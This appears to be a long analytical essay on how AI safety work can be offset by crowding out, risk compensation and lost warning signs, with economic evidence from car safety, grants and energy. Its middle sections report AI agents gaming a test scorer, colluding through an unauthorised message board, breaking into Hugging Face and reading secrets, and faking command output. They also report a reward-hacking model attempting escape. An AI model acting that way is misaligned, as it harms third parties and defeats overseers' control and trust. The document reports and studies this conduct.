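| What changes | Rule-breaking solved | Weapons help solved | Hidden fault solved | Deployment | Years exposed to the hidden fault |
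|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 8 | 2 |
| Extra work on both visible problems | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 5 | 5 |
| Extra work on rule-breaking only | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 8 | 2 |
| Extra work on the hidden fault | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 7 | Year 8 | 0 |
| Leaders learn about the hidden fault | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 |

In this example, the extra work on visible problems has no direct safety benefit, because the company would have waited for the solutions anyway. It only brings deployment forward by three years. People would get the system's ordinary benefits sooner, but Dai considers only the risk of an existential catastrophe.

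Explaining the hidden fault to the leaders protects people just as well as fixing it early. Dai thinks this kind of explaining is the most important work. When a researcher solves an obscure problem, companies may not use the solution because they don't think they have the problem.

### Do leaders really wait?

Several commenters doubted that leaders would hold back. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone had clearly shown them that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

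If leaders won't wait, fixing visible problems can't bring deployment forward. Suppose the system in the example is ready in year 4 apart from its safety problems:

| How long leaders will wait | Extra work on visible problems | Deployment | Years exposed to rule-breaking | Years exposed to weapons help | Years exposed to the hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As long as necessary | No | Year 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
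| As long as necessary | Yes | Year 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Until year 6 at most | No | Year 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Until year 6 at most | Yes | Year 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Not at all | No | Year 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Not at all | Yes | Year 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

If leaders won't wait at all, the extra work has no downside. If they will wait until year 6, the work spares people two years of weapons help but exposes them to the hidden fault for one more year. That reduces the overall danger if a year of weapons help is more than half as dangerous as a year of the hidden fault.

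Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever safety problems would delay deployment, which makes it narrower. One commenter thought weaknesses in Anthropic's model spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, would never make the company slow down. On this view, if Carlsmith didn't work on the spec, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, but with a worse spec.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a visible problem can delay a release by a month or two, but it is not evidence that a company would wait for years. Solving such a problem sooner might bring a release forward by weeks or months, unless companies become much more patient.

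### How separate are visible and hidden problems?

Dai treats problems as either legible or illegible for simplicity, but acknowledges that they lie on a spectrum. A commenter argued that working on a partly understood problem can make it easier to understand. For example, if researchers keep finding ways around chatbot safeguards, their results may persuade policymakers to be more cautious.

A problem can also be obvious to safety researchers but not to executives. Researchers who study how today's models might deceive their developers may already be working on a problem that many leaders don't see. Some of these researchers expect leaders to notice such problems as AI becomes more capable, and want to have solutions ready by then. Dai is less confident that leaders will ever notice the philosophical problems he worries about.

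Dai argues that once leaders understand a problem, solving it can quickly go from helpful to harmful if other problems remain hidden, so researchers should be ready to move on. One commenter objected that problems are often easiest to solve at that stage, because researchers can finally produce them in experiments. If so, researchers who followed Dai's advice might leave when they could make the most progress.

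Fixing a visible problem can also change a hidden one. Another commenter worried that researchers often make hidden problems worse, and gave training on human feedback as the main example. A model that learns to please its raters may just get better at hiding its faults.

A company that stops its models from cheating on tasks because customers dislike it may also prevent more dangerous behaviour that those customers would never see. An experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests this. Researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. In the cybersecurity simulations, neither the same model before this training nor any of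 the several public Anthropic models tested behaved as badly. The evidence is limited, because Anthropic tested its own models and a model might behave differently outside a simulation.

### The risk-awareness cycle

Companies and governments often learn about a problem only when something goes wrong. A *warning sign* is a visible incident or finding that makes them, or the public, take a risk more seriously. Warning signs are part of a cycle:

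1. An incident makes people more concerned about AI risk.
2. Companies do more safety work, or governments require them to.
3. The extra work prevents incidents.
4. People become less concerned, and safety work falls behind again.

The cycle works like a thermostat, with safety work settling at the level that seems adequate given the incidents people have seen. Suppose AI systems would cause 12 public incidents a year without any safety work, and each unit of safety work prevents one. Companies and governments do more work when there are more than two incidents a year and cut back when there are fewer, so they settle at 10 units. If a charity supplies 3 units, companies and governments eventually cut back to 7, and there are still two incidents a year. The charity would have to supply more than 10 units by itself to keep incidents below two.

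Here, by preventing incidents, the charity's work removes the reason for others to do more later, even if no company had planned to buy that work. In the commercial spending model, by contrast, a company cuts its budget because someone else has done the work it was going to buy.

The cycle is much less regular in practice. A serious incident can come without public warning, and a government may take years to respond or do too much at once. As AI becomes more capable, preventing the same number of incidents takes more safety work. A company whose safety work doesn't keep up will eventually have a large incident.

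The bigger problem is that people respond to the danger they see. A model that has learned to behave well when watched may cause few incidents even though it is very dangerous. The cycle of incidents and responses then settles at far too little safety work.

### When should each kind of safety work happen?

The cycle can correct mistakes only while people survive them. Once an AI system is capable of taking over, poor safety might lead to a takeover without earlier warning. People who accept this argument therefore hope that clear warning signs appear before then and lead governments to agree on strict rules or a treaty. They think safety work that prevents small incidents now could be slightly harmful, because those incidents might have prompted stronger action. They think the harm would be only slight because early incidents might instead prompt modest fixes that prevent later, more persuasive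 incidents.

The argument divides the future into three periods, and the value of each kind of work depends on the period:

| Kind of work | Before AI could take over | When only safeguards prevent a takeover | When safeguards no longer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and containment | Worth researching, but may prevent public warning signs | Essential | Too weak |
| Tests that reveal misbehaviour | Raise concern, but may catch a problem before the public sees it | Very useful | Probably too late |
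| Making current models behave better | May prevent warning signs | May prevent warning signs | Useful if the methods still work on far stronger models |
| Theory for far stronger models | Doesn't prevent warning signs | Doesn't prevent warning signs | Essential |
| Policy advocacy and ways to verify a treaty | Prepares governments to act after an incident | Urgent | Probably too late |

Following this timetable strictly would be dangerous. Nobody knows when AI will become capable of a takeover, and it could be soon. Companies also need time to install monitoring and containment and to learn from their mistakes. A company that put off using these safeguards to get more warning signs might not have them working in time.

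Theoretical work, policy advocacy and research on verifying treaties avoid much of this difficulty. They do little to prevent incidents today, so they don't remove the warning signs that might lead others to act.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is the best test so far of how people respond to a warning sign. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and had switched off some of the safeguards in its customers' models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to find out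 how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack didn't improve the agents' scores, because the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to defeat. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

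The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored passwords and other secrets. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

OpenAI had already received smaller warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found that some agents had reached the internet. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. These warnings led to little extra safety work.

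In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI's security team fixed the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the system, which also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, although the people in charge of the response didn't know that agents had been working together. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board, and three days later they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. This is a small version of the problem Dai describes, because staff fixed the visible fault and carried on while a more serious one remained hidden. However, OpenAI might have restarted the tests even without the repair.

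OpenAI says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In that case, Hugging Face might have come to no harm, but the public might never have heard about the problem.

### How companies responded

OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, though it didn't say how many. It also paused some training, put more computing power into monitoring and changed its rules for emergencies. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity. OpenAI said these measures had delayed its research at significant cost.

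Anthropic, a rival, confirms that OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the attack also prompted it to review records of its own tests. The review began two days after the disclosure, as the congressman Casar (2026) pointed out in a letter to Anthropic. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. It then paused some tests and training, and built a system to stop agents that try to escape.

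Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It did this because its security team had decided that the company's defences weren't keeping up with its more capable models and growing use of agents, not in response to the attack. The effort began in early April, and most teams had finished by early summer.

A company can therefore increase its safety work without a public incident. This weakens the case for valuing incidents, though Anthropic had private warnings. In February it undid three days of a model's training after finding signs of cheating. In April it froze and reviewed its training tasks, and found problems with more than 10% of them. Even so, the spring effort largely overlooked tests by outside partners, where the three incidents took place.

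These responses show that a public incident can quickly change what companies do, but not how long the change will last. Neither company has published enough about its staffing to show whether it will keep more people on safety once its emergency work ends.

### Public concern and government action

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 US elections said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But many of these voters may have been thinking about data centers rather than AI itself. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centers. A single poll taken after the attack also can't show how much concern had risen from its earlier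 level.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

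The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and it applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began during a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Other developments are easier to credit to the attack. The Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. In November, 26 members of the House formed an AI safety caucus. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that seven of them were Republicans and that the caucus's announcement cited the attack as a reason for Congress to act.

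People familiar with a bipartisan safety bill in the Senate said its main motivation was an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The attack may have made senators more receptive to the researcher's warning, but it did not cause everything Congress did afterwards.

The strongest federal response so far, the White House accord, is voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes President Trump as still resisting anything that might hinder the industry. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they will need his signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Companies changed their practices within weeks, but nearly five months later Congress was still debating what the law should be. If powerful AI arrives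 soon, a warning sign may come too late for Congress to pass a law in response, even if it persuades most lawmakers.

### Are warning signs worth the harm?

The most obvious objection to welcoming incidents is that they harm people who never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test. The next victim could be a hospital or a power company, and people could die. Someone who can prevent such an incident but chooses not to is partly responsible for it, even if a good law follows.

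An incident could also lead to a bad law. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and a good law would halve it. An incident that makes such a law 10 percentage points more likely reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. But if the incident also makes a bad law 10 percentage points more likely, and that law would raise the risk to 30%, the two effects cancel out. Frightened lawmakers might, for example, pass weak national rules that replace stronger state rules. As introduced in the House, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws.

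People may also get used to incidents. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Each disclosure could add to the pressure for action, but it could also make such attacks seem like a normal part of developing AI. In that case, letting more incidents happen wouldn't raise concern.

Future incidents may also be harder to see. Greenblatt reports that in more than 7% of the records he and his colleagues examined, agents had faked the output of a command. These fakes were easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. More capable agents could hide their actions much better, so a plan that relies on clear warnings may fail when people most need those warnings.

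Companies can raise awareness without letting anyone come to harm. They can publish near misses, including alerts that staff acted on in time, and let outside investigators examine them. Researchers can also produce dangerous behaviour in a closed simulation, as Anthropic did with its cheating model. These findings may alarm the public less than a real attack, but they can still reach the people who need them. Anthropic found its three incidents after reading about someone else's.

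## How large are such offsets where they have been measured?

Nobody has measured the offset rate of AI safety work. The AI race experiment with paid volunteers tested how people respond to a rival's risk-taking, not to safer technology. But economists have spent fifty years measuring similar reactions to car safety rules, grants, job programmes and energy efficiency. Their estimates range from below zero to about 100%.

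### Car safety rules

In 1966 the US government introduced rules requiring seat belts and other safety devices in cars. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers responded by taking more risks. He estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. He found no benefit, as he recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, which implies an offset of about 100%. There were more accidents, but each tended to do less harm.

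Accounts of who died differ. In the interview, Peltzman says the number of driver deaths didn't change. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) and Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* both describe him as finding that deaths outside the car cancelled the gain to people inside it. The difference matters because pedestrians, unlike drivers, don't choose the extra risk.

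Other economists soon found smaller offsets than Peltzman had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman now calls his study "primitive". He says his critics accept that drivers react and dispute only how much.

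Seat belt laws provide a better test because American states adopted them in different years. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Cohen and Einav used data from all 50 states and Washington, DC for 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who don't wear seat belts and should die more often if belts make drivers careless. They found that belts saved many people in cars and had no significant effect on deaths among these other groups.

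Some earlier studies found that higher seat belt use was associated with more deaths. Cohen and Einav think those studies got the cause backwards, since people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. When they used seat belt laws to isolate changes in belt use unrelated to local danger, the association disappeared.

They also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the federal government's estimate of 5,536. If risk compensation explained the whole gap, the offset would be 46–73%. But the government may have overestimated how much belts help people who wear them only because the law requires it. The test on pedestrians can't rule out compensation, though, because it misses reckless driving that endangers only the people in the car.

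Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths in cars by 5–9%. Most estimates show no rise in deaths outside cars. But when the researchers gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed a rise after states switched from a weaker law to this stricter kind.

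The study also checked whether drivers gradually offset the benefit. In one version of the analysis, deaths in cars were about 5% lower in a law's first year and about 9% lower after four or more years. So there is no sign of a delayed offset, although growing belt use could have hidden one.

### Why the offset is hard to measure

A single study can leave even the direction of an effect uncertain, as one on airbags did. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, including many who had no accident. During the study, 271 of them switched to a car with an airbag. The estimated effect of airbags was to reduce the chance of an accident with a visible injury, or worse, by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything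 from 69% fewer such accidents to 29% more.

The paper compares this with a government prediction of up to 40%, which would imply an offset of about 50%, but the plausible range for the offset is −73% to 173%. Elsewhere, the paper describes the prediction as a 20% reduction in injuries and up to 40% in deaths. Compared with a predicted 20%, the central estimate implies no offset.

Winston and colleagues conclude that drivers traded safety for faster trips, but their data included only 16 accidents with a visible injury or worse, too few to distinguish a large offset from no offset. Their conclusion may still be true, and they cite other research in which taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed the car in front more closely.

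More data doesn't help if it leaves out the right cases. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, criticise two common methods:

- Crash tests measure how well a belt protects a dummy at a given speed. They can't show whether a real driver with a belt would go faster.
- Police reports cover only drivers who crashed. They leave out everyone who avoided a crash by driving carefully.

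They have more confidence in studies that compare whole states, but such studies are possible only when states happened to change the relevant laws at different times.

### Racing drivers

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell suggests that the reaction to safety measures may be larger in racing than on ordinary roads, and larger on roads than in aviation, because the gains from recklessness differ. Driving recklessly can win a race but saves most drivers only a few minutes, and flying recklessly would gain passengers almost nothing.

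Racing is also easier to study. Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) used records from NASCAR, the American stock-car series. With these, they could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in similar weather as cars became safer, Sobel explains in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). They found that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving in data from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015).

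Suppose this means that each crash is 10% less likely to injure the driver, but there are 2% more crashes. Injuries then fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, an offset of 18%. Andrew Maness later studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013. *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (2014) reports that he found up to 3.8% more recklessness for the same improvement, an offset of up to 34% by the same calculation.

The evidence that NASCAR drivers react is strong, but by these figures they give up only about a fifth to a third of their extra safety. That is a smaller effect than Trammell suggests in calling the NASCAR evidence for a large compensation effect especially strong.

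That calculation counts only drivers. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied NASCAR races around the time the sport introduced a device that protects a driver's head and neck. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, according to Econlib, but there were more accidents. The abstract quoted in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009) adds that spectators and pit crews, who weren't wearing the device, faced more risk.

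The same change in driving can therefore produce very different offsets, depending on who gets hurt. Take Sobel and Nesbit's figures and assume that injuries to bystanders rise by 2% along with crashes:

| Drivers' share of all injuries at the start | Change if drivers don't react | Change after they react | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −10% | −8.2% | 18% |
| 50% | −5% | −3.1% | 38% |
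| 10% | −1% | +1% | 198% |

The device makes things worse overall if drivers suffer less than about a fifth of the injuries. Even a small increase in recklessness can outweigh the benefit of a safety measure that protects only a few of the people at risk.

The largest estimate from racing comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset of about 100%. So even when rewards are concentrated on winners, the offset can vary widely between two forms of motor racing.

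### Grants to charities and scientists

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, followed more than 8,000 American charities. They estimated that a government grant reduced a charity's private donations by about 75% of the grant's value. Almost all of this drop happened because the charity spent less on fundraising, not because donors lost interest. Governments don't give grants at random, though, so the estimate depends on how well they separated the effect of a grant from the reasons a charity received one.

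A British study, by contrast, found that winning a grant didn't reduce a charity's other income on average. *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) compared charities that won grants funded by the national lottery with others that applied and failed. Small charities benefited most from winning.

*Government Support and Charitable Donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) reviewed studies of how government funding affects private giving. In experiments, where people usually divide small sums in a laboratory, an extra dollar from the government reduced giving by 64 cents on average. In studies of real donations, it increased giving by 6 cents. Unlike participants in an experiment, most real donors don't know how much the government has given.

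Public research money seems to attract private research more often than it replaces it. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay and colleagues, 2019) studied the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Its rules sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to how promising they are. An extra $10 million in funding led to 2.7 more patents for drug and biotechnology companies. The study measured patents rather than company spending, so it can't give an offset rate for spending.

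In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) used changes in defence budgets across rich countries and found that 10% more government spending on research in an industry led to 5–6% more private spending on research. That is a negative offset, though defence contracts may attract private money for reasons that don't apply to other research.

A shortage of scientists can also limit what extra funding achieves. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that much of the increase in American research spending went into higher pay for existing scientists. He concluded that estimates of the spending's effect that ignore this may be 30–50% too high, which implies an offset of 23–33%.

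### Jobs and degrees

Most studies of job programmes compare people who got help with people who didn't. If the first group took jobs from the second, the programme looks good even when it has created no jobs. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) solved this problem in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* For each of 235 local job markets in France, they randomly decided what share of the young, educated jobseekers would be offered help (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), and then randomly chose which jobseekers would get the offer.

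Eight months later, jobseekers assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than unassigned jobseekers in the same town. But the unassigned jobseekers did worse than similar people in towns without the programme. The gains also faded, and Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit, so the offset was close to 100%. Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. We can't tell from this experiment what happens when a field has money to hire and too few good applicants.

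Subsidies for students can produce a similar result through pay. Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, simulated a $500 increase in support for American college tuition. Enrolment would rise by 5.3% if wages stayed the same. But more graduates would lower graduate pay and put other people off college, so enrolment would rise by only 0.46%, an offset of 91%.

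This figure comes from a model, not a real subsidy, and is sensitive to the model's assumptions. Lee (2005), in *An Estimable Dynamic General Equilibrium Model of Work, Schooling, and Occupational Choice*, modelled how people move between occupations and found that most of the rise in enrolment would remain after such offsets.

### Energy efficiency

A more efficient car makes each mile cheaper, so its owner may drive more, an effect called *rebound*. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016) reviewed the evidence and found little support for claims that efficiency usually increases total energy use.

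Rebound is larger when researchers count the whole economy, because people spend the money they save on other things that use energy, and cheaper energy services help industries grow. *Energy Efficiency and Economy-Wide Rebound Effects* (Brockway and colleagues, 2021) concluded that these reactions may remove more than half of the expected savings. Some of the studies it reviewed estimated a rebound above 100%. However, most of these studies use computer models, and their results depend heavily on how easily the models let companies replace labour and machines with energy.

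### The estimates side by side

| Field | Estimated offset | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First US car safety rules (Peltzman) | About 100%, but later studies found much less | Drivers gain a little time from extra risk |
| Seat belt laws (Cohen and Einav; Anderson and colleagues) | No clear rise in deaths outside cars | The same, and police enforce the law |
| Airbags (Winston and colleagues) | Anywhere from −73% to 173% | Too few injuries to measure it |
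| NASCAR (Sobel and Nesbit; Maness) | 18–34%, counting only drivers | Small gains in speed decide races |
| Formula One, 1963–1973 | About 100% | The same |
| Grants to US charities (Andreoni and Payne) | About 75% | Charities cut their own fundraising |
| Grants to UK charities (Andreoni, Payne and Smith) | About 0% or below | Strongest benefit for small charities |
| Government-funded research (Moretti and colleagues) | Below 0% | Companies can build on the work |
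| Research spending and scientists' pay (Goolsbee) | 23–33% | Scientists are scarce |
| Help for French jobseekers (Crépon and colleagues) | Close to 100% | Many applicants compete for few jobs |
| Tuition subsidies (Heckman and colleagues; Lee) | 91% in one model, much less in another | Graduates' pay falls as their number grows |
| Energy efficiency, whole economy (Brockway and colleagues) | Over 50% | Savings pay for more energy use |

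The percentages measure different things, such as injuries, dollars and college places, so averaging them would be meaningless.

### Which of these conditions does AI development share?

The comparison works best for funding. A new grant may lead an AI safety organisation to send fewer applications to other funders. Andreoni and Payne's 75% estimate is a reason to check for this, but the British results show that it doesn't always happen. The French experiment is relevant to training programmes that prepare many people for a few posts, but much less relevant to hiring an experienced research leader whom nobody else could replace.

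Releasing an AI model is harder to compare with driving faster. A small lead can be worth a lot to an AI company, as it can to a racing driver. But several AI companies can earn billions of dollars at once, while a race has only one winner. AI companies may also respond more slowly, because training a more powerful model can take months, and a driver can respond to a safer car in the next race.

AI development differs most from ordinary driving in who gets hurt. A reckless driver is usually among the first people at risk, whereas nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be people who had no say in the system's release. This makes the bottom row of the NASCAR calculation more relevant than the top one. For example, a safeguard that protects only a company's own customers might encourage the company to release a system that is dangerous to everyone else, but one that also protects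 those other people would be much less likely to backfire.

Only a few companies build the most powerful AI, so one company's decision could make the offset on a particular project zero or well over 100%. A seat belt law, by contrast, affects millions of drivers, so the cautious and the reckless average out. An average from another field therefore can't predict what one AI company will do. However, a regulator can watch a few companies much more closely than it can watch millions of drivers.

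Rare disasters also give people little chance to learn how much risk they are taking. Building Speed recounts that when Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks, while the danger felt new and people were careful, and then returned to normal. It also counted only four full-time NASCAR drivers in 2015 who had been on the track when Dale Earnhardt Sr. died in 2001. Careless drivers at least see crashes that remind them of the danger, but an AI company that becomes careless about an irreversible catastrophe may get no such reminder.

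The methods in these studies also can't measure the effect of safety work on catastrophes that haven't happened, since even 16 serious accidents were too few to measure the effect of airbags. Researchers would have to study more common events, such as changes to release dates, safety budgets or the permissions that companies give their agents. They would also need to know about the models a company chose not to release, because a list of AI incidents has the same gap as police crash reports.

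## How can these effects be built into an estimate for a particular project?

Without a measured offset rate for AI safety work, a donor can guess the size of each reaction and combine the guesses:

total = *D* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*) − *s*

- *D* is the direct effect.
- *c* is the share of it lost to crowding out.
- *r* is the share of the remaining benefit lost to risk compensation.
- *s* is the risk that the project adds in other ways, through capability spillover, resources freed for capabilities work and lost warning signs.

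### A worked example

Suppose a charity is considering funding a method that trains agents to stay within their permissions. The numbers are illustrative, and a unit could stand for any small amount of risk.

If nobody reacted, the method would reduce risk by 10 units. AI companies would have done half of this work themselves, so *c* is 0.5 and 5 units remain. The companies use up 30% of that by giving their agents more access to customers' systems, which leaves 3.5. The project also adds 1 unit of risk: 0.5 because the agents bring in more revenue, 0.2 because companies spend some of the money they save on capabilities, and 0.3 because governments see fewer incidents. The total is

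10 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) − 1 = 2.5 units

Reactions undo three-quarters of the direct effect, but the project still helps. It would do harm if *s* were above 3.5, or if *r* were above 0.8 with *s* still at 1.

Crowding out of up to 100% can't reverse the benefit by itself. If the companies would have done all the work anyway, the first part of the formula is zero, and any harm comes from *s*. Risk compensation can reverse the benefit, because an *r* above 1 makes the first part negative. Crowding out then limits the damage, because companies have less extra safety to overreact to. With *r* at 1.2, the project adds 3 units of risk if *c* is zero, but only 2 if *c* is 0.5.

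### What uncertainty does to the answer

Nobody knows *r* or *s* precisely, so it is better to give each a range. Suppose the donor keeps *D* at 10 and *c* at 0.5, but considers three possible values for each of the others. The table shows the total benefit in each case, with the donor's probabilities in brackets:

| | *s* = 0 (25%) | *s* = 1 (50%) | *s* = 4 (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.1 (25%) | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
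| *r* = 0.3 (50%) | 3.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| *r* = 1.1 (25%) | −0.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 |

If *r* and *s* are unrelated, the expected benefit is 1.25 units, half the original estimate, because the bad surprises are bigger than the good ones. The project has a 37.5% chance of doing harm.

These two figures can change separately. Suppose *r* and *s* are always both low, both in the middle or both high, perhaps because both depend on how aggressive the companies are. The expected benefit is still 1.25 and the chance of harm falls to 25%, but the chance of the worst outcome rises from about 6% to 25%.

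A donor with many projects to choose from should mostly go by expected benefit. A 37.5% chance of harm isn't enough reason to turn a project down, but it is a good reason to investigate. If the donor could learn *r* before paying, and turned the project down when *r* was 1.1, the expected benefit would rise from 1.25 to 1.75.

### Mistakes in counting

A donor can easily count one reaction twice. If a company releases an agent early because the agent has become both safer and more useful, the early release could go under *r* or *s*, but not both. When a company drops its own safety project, the lost safety work belongs in *c*, and only the harm from what the company does with the savings belongs in *s*. Lost warning signs are harder to place. If a prevented incident would have led companies to do more safety work, the donor could treat the loss of that work as crowding out or as a side effect.

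Another mistake is to list only the harmful reactions. Trammell warns in *Notes on risk compensation* that a model containing only risk compensation isn't a realistic model of anything. Reactions can also help, as when rivals copy the method or another funder pays to extend it. If such reactions lowered *c* from 0.5 to 0.2 in the worked example, the total would rise from 2.5 to 4.6. Any of the terms can be negative.

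### Four kinds of safety work

| Kind of work | Crowding out | Risk compensation | Side effects | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making current models behave | High | Possibly high | Possibly high | Whether companies would have done it |
| Evaluations | Low if independent | Could go either way | Usually low | What companies do with the results |
| Long-range alignment theory | Low | Low for now | Low | Whether it ever works |
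| Verification tools for agreements | Low | Possibly below zero | Low | Whether anyone signs an agreement |

**Making current models behave.** Companies want well-behaved products, so *c* could be close to 1. It may be much lower for a researcher who looks for problems customers would never notice.

Critics of company safety teams worry more about *s*. They think these teams make a company look much safer than it is, so fewer people push for limits on AI. This would make the work harmful even if it improved the models slightly. Others are less pessimistic about the methods themselves and think even crude ones might keep working long enough for AI to take over important safety research.

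*When is AI safety research harmful* adds that whether extra research helps or does harm may depend on how systems fail. If making a system partly safe leads to fewer or smaller accidents, more research helps. If a system either works safely or fails completely, some extra research may only persuade a company to deploy one that will fail.

**Evaluations.** When *D* is zero, as it often is for a test, the formula doesn't help, and listing what could happen after the test works better. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of finding a fault that the company would have missed, and that fixing it would reduce risk by 20 units. Otherwise the test finds nothing, and the reassured company releases its model early, adding 4 units of risk. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 4 = 3.2 units. The test would do harm on average if false reassurance added more than about 8.6 units.

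Supporters of evaluations expect them to find faults or slow down a careless company. Sceptics expect companies to advertise good results and dispute bad ones. Crowding out is probably low for independent tests. Coefficient Giving still sees a need for more specialised outside auditors, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from its AI team.

For **long-range alignment theory**, crowding out and side effects are both low, so nearly all the uncertainty is in *D*. If a theory has a 1% chance of working and would then reduce risk by 1,000 units, *D* is 10. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% would get 1. A tenfold disagreement like this changes the estimate more than any plausible guess about crowding out. Risk compensation is low for now, but it would rise if the theory worked, because much more powerful systems would then be attractive to build.

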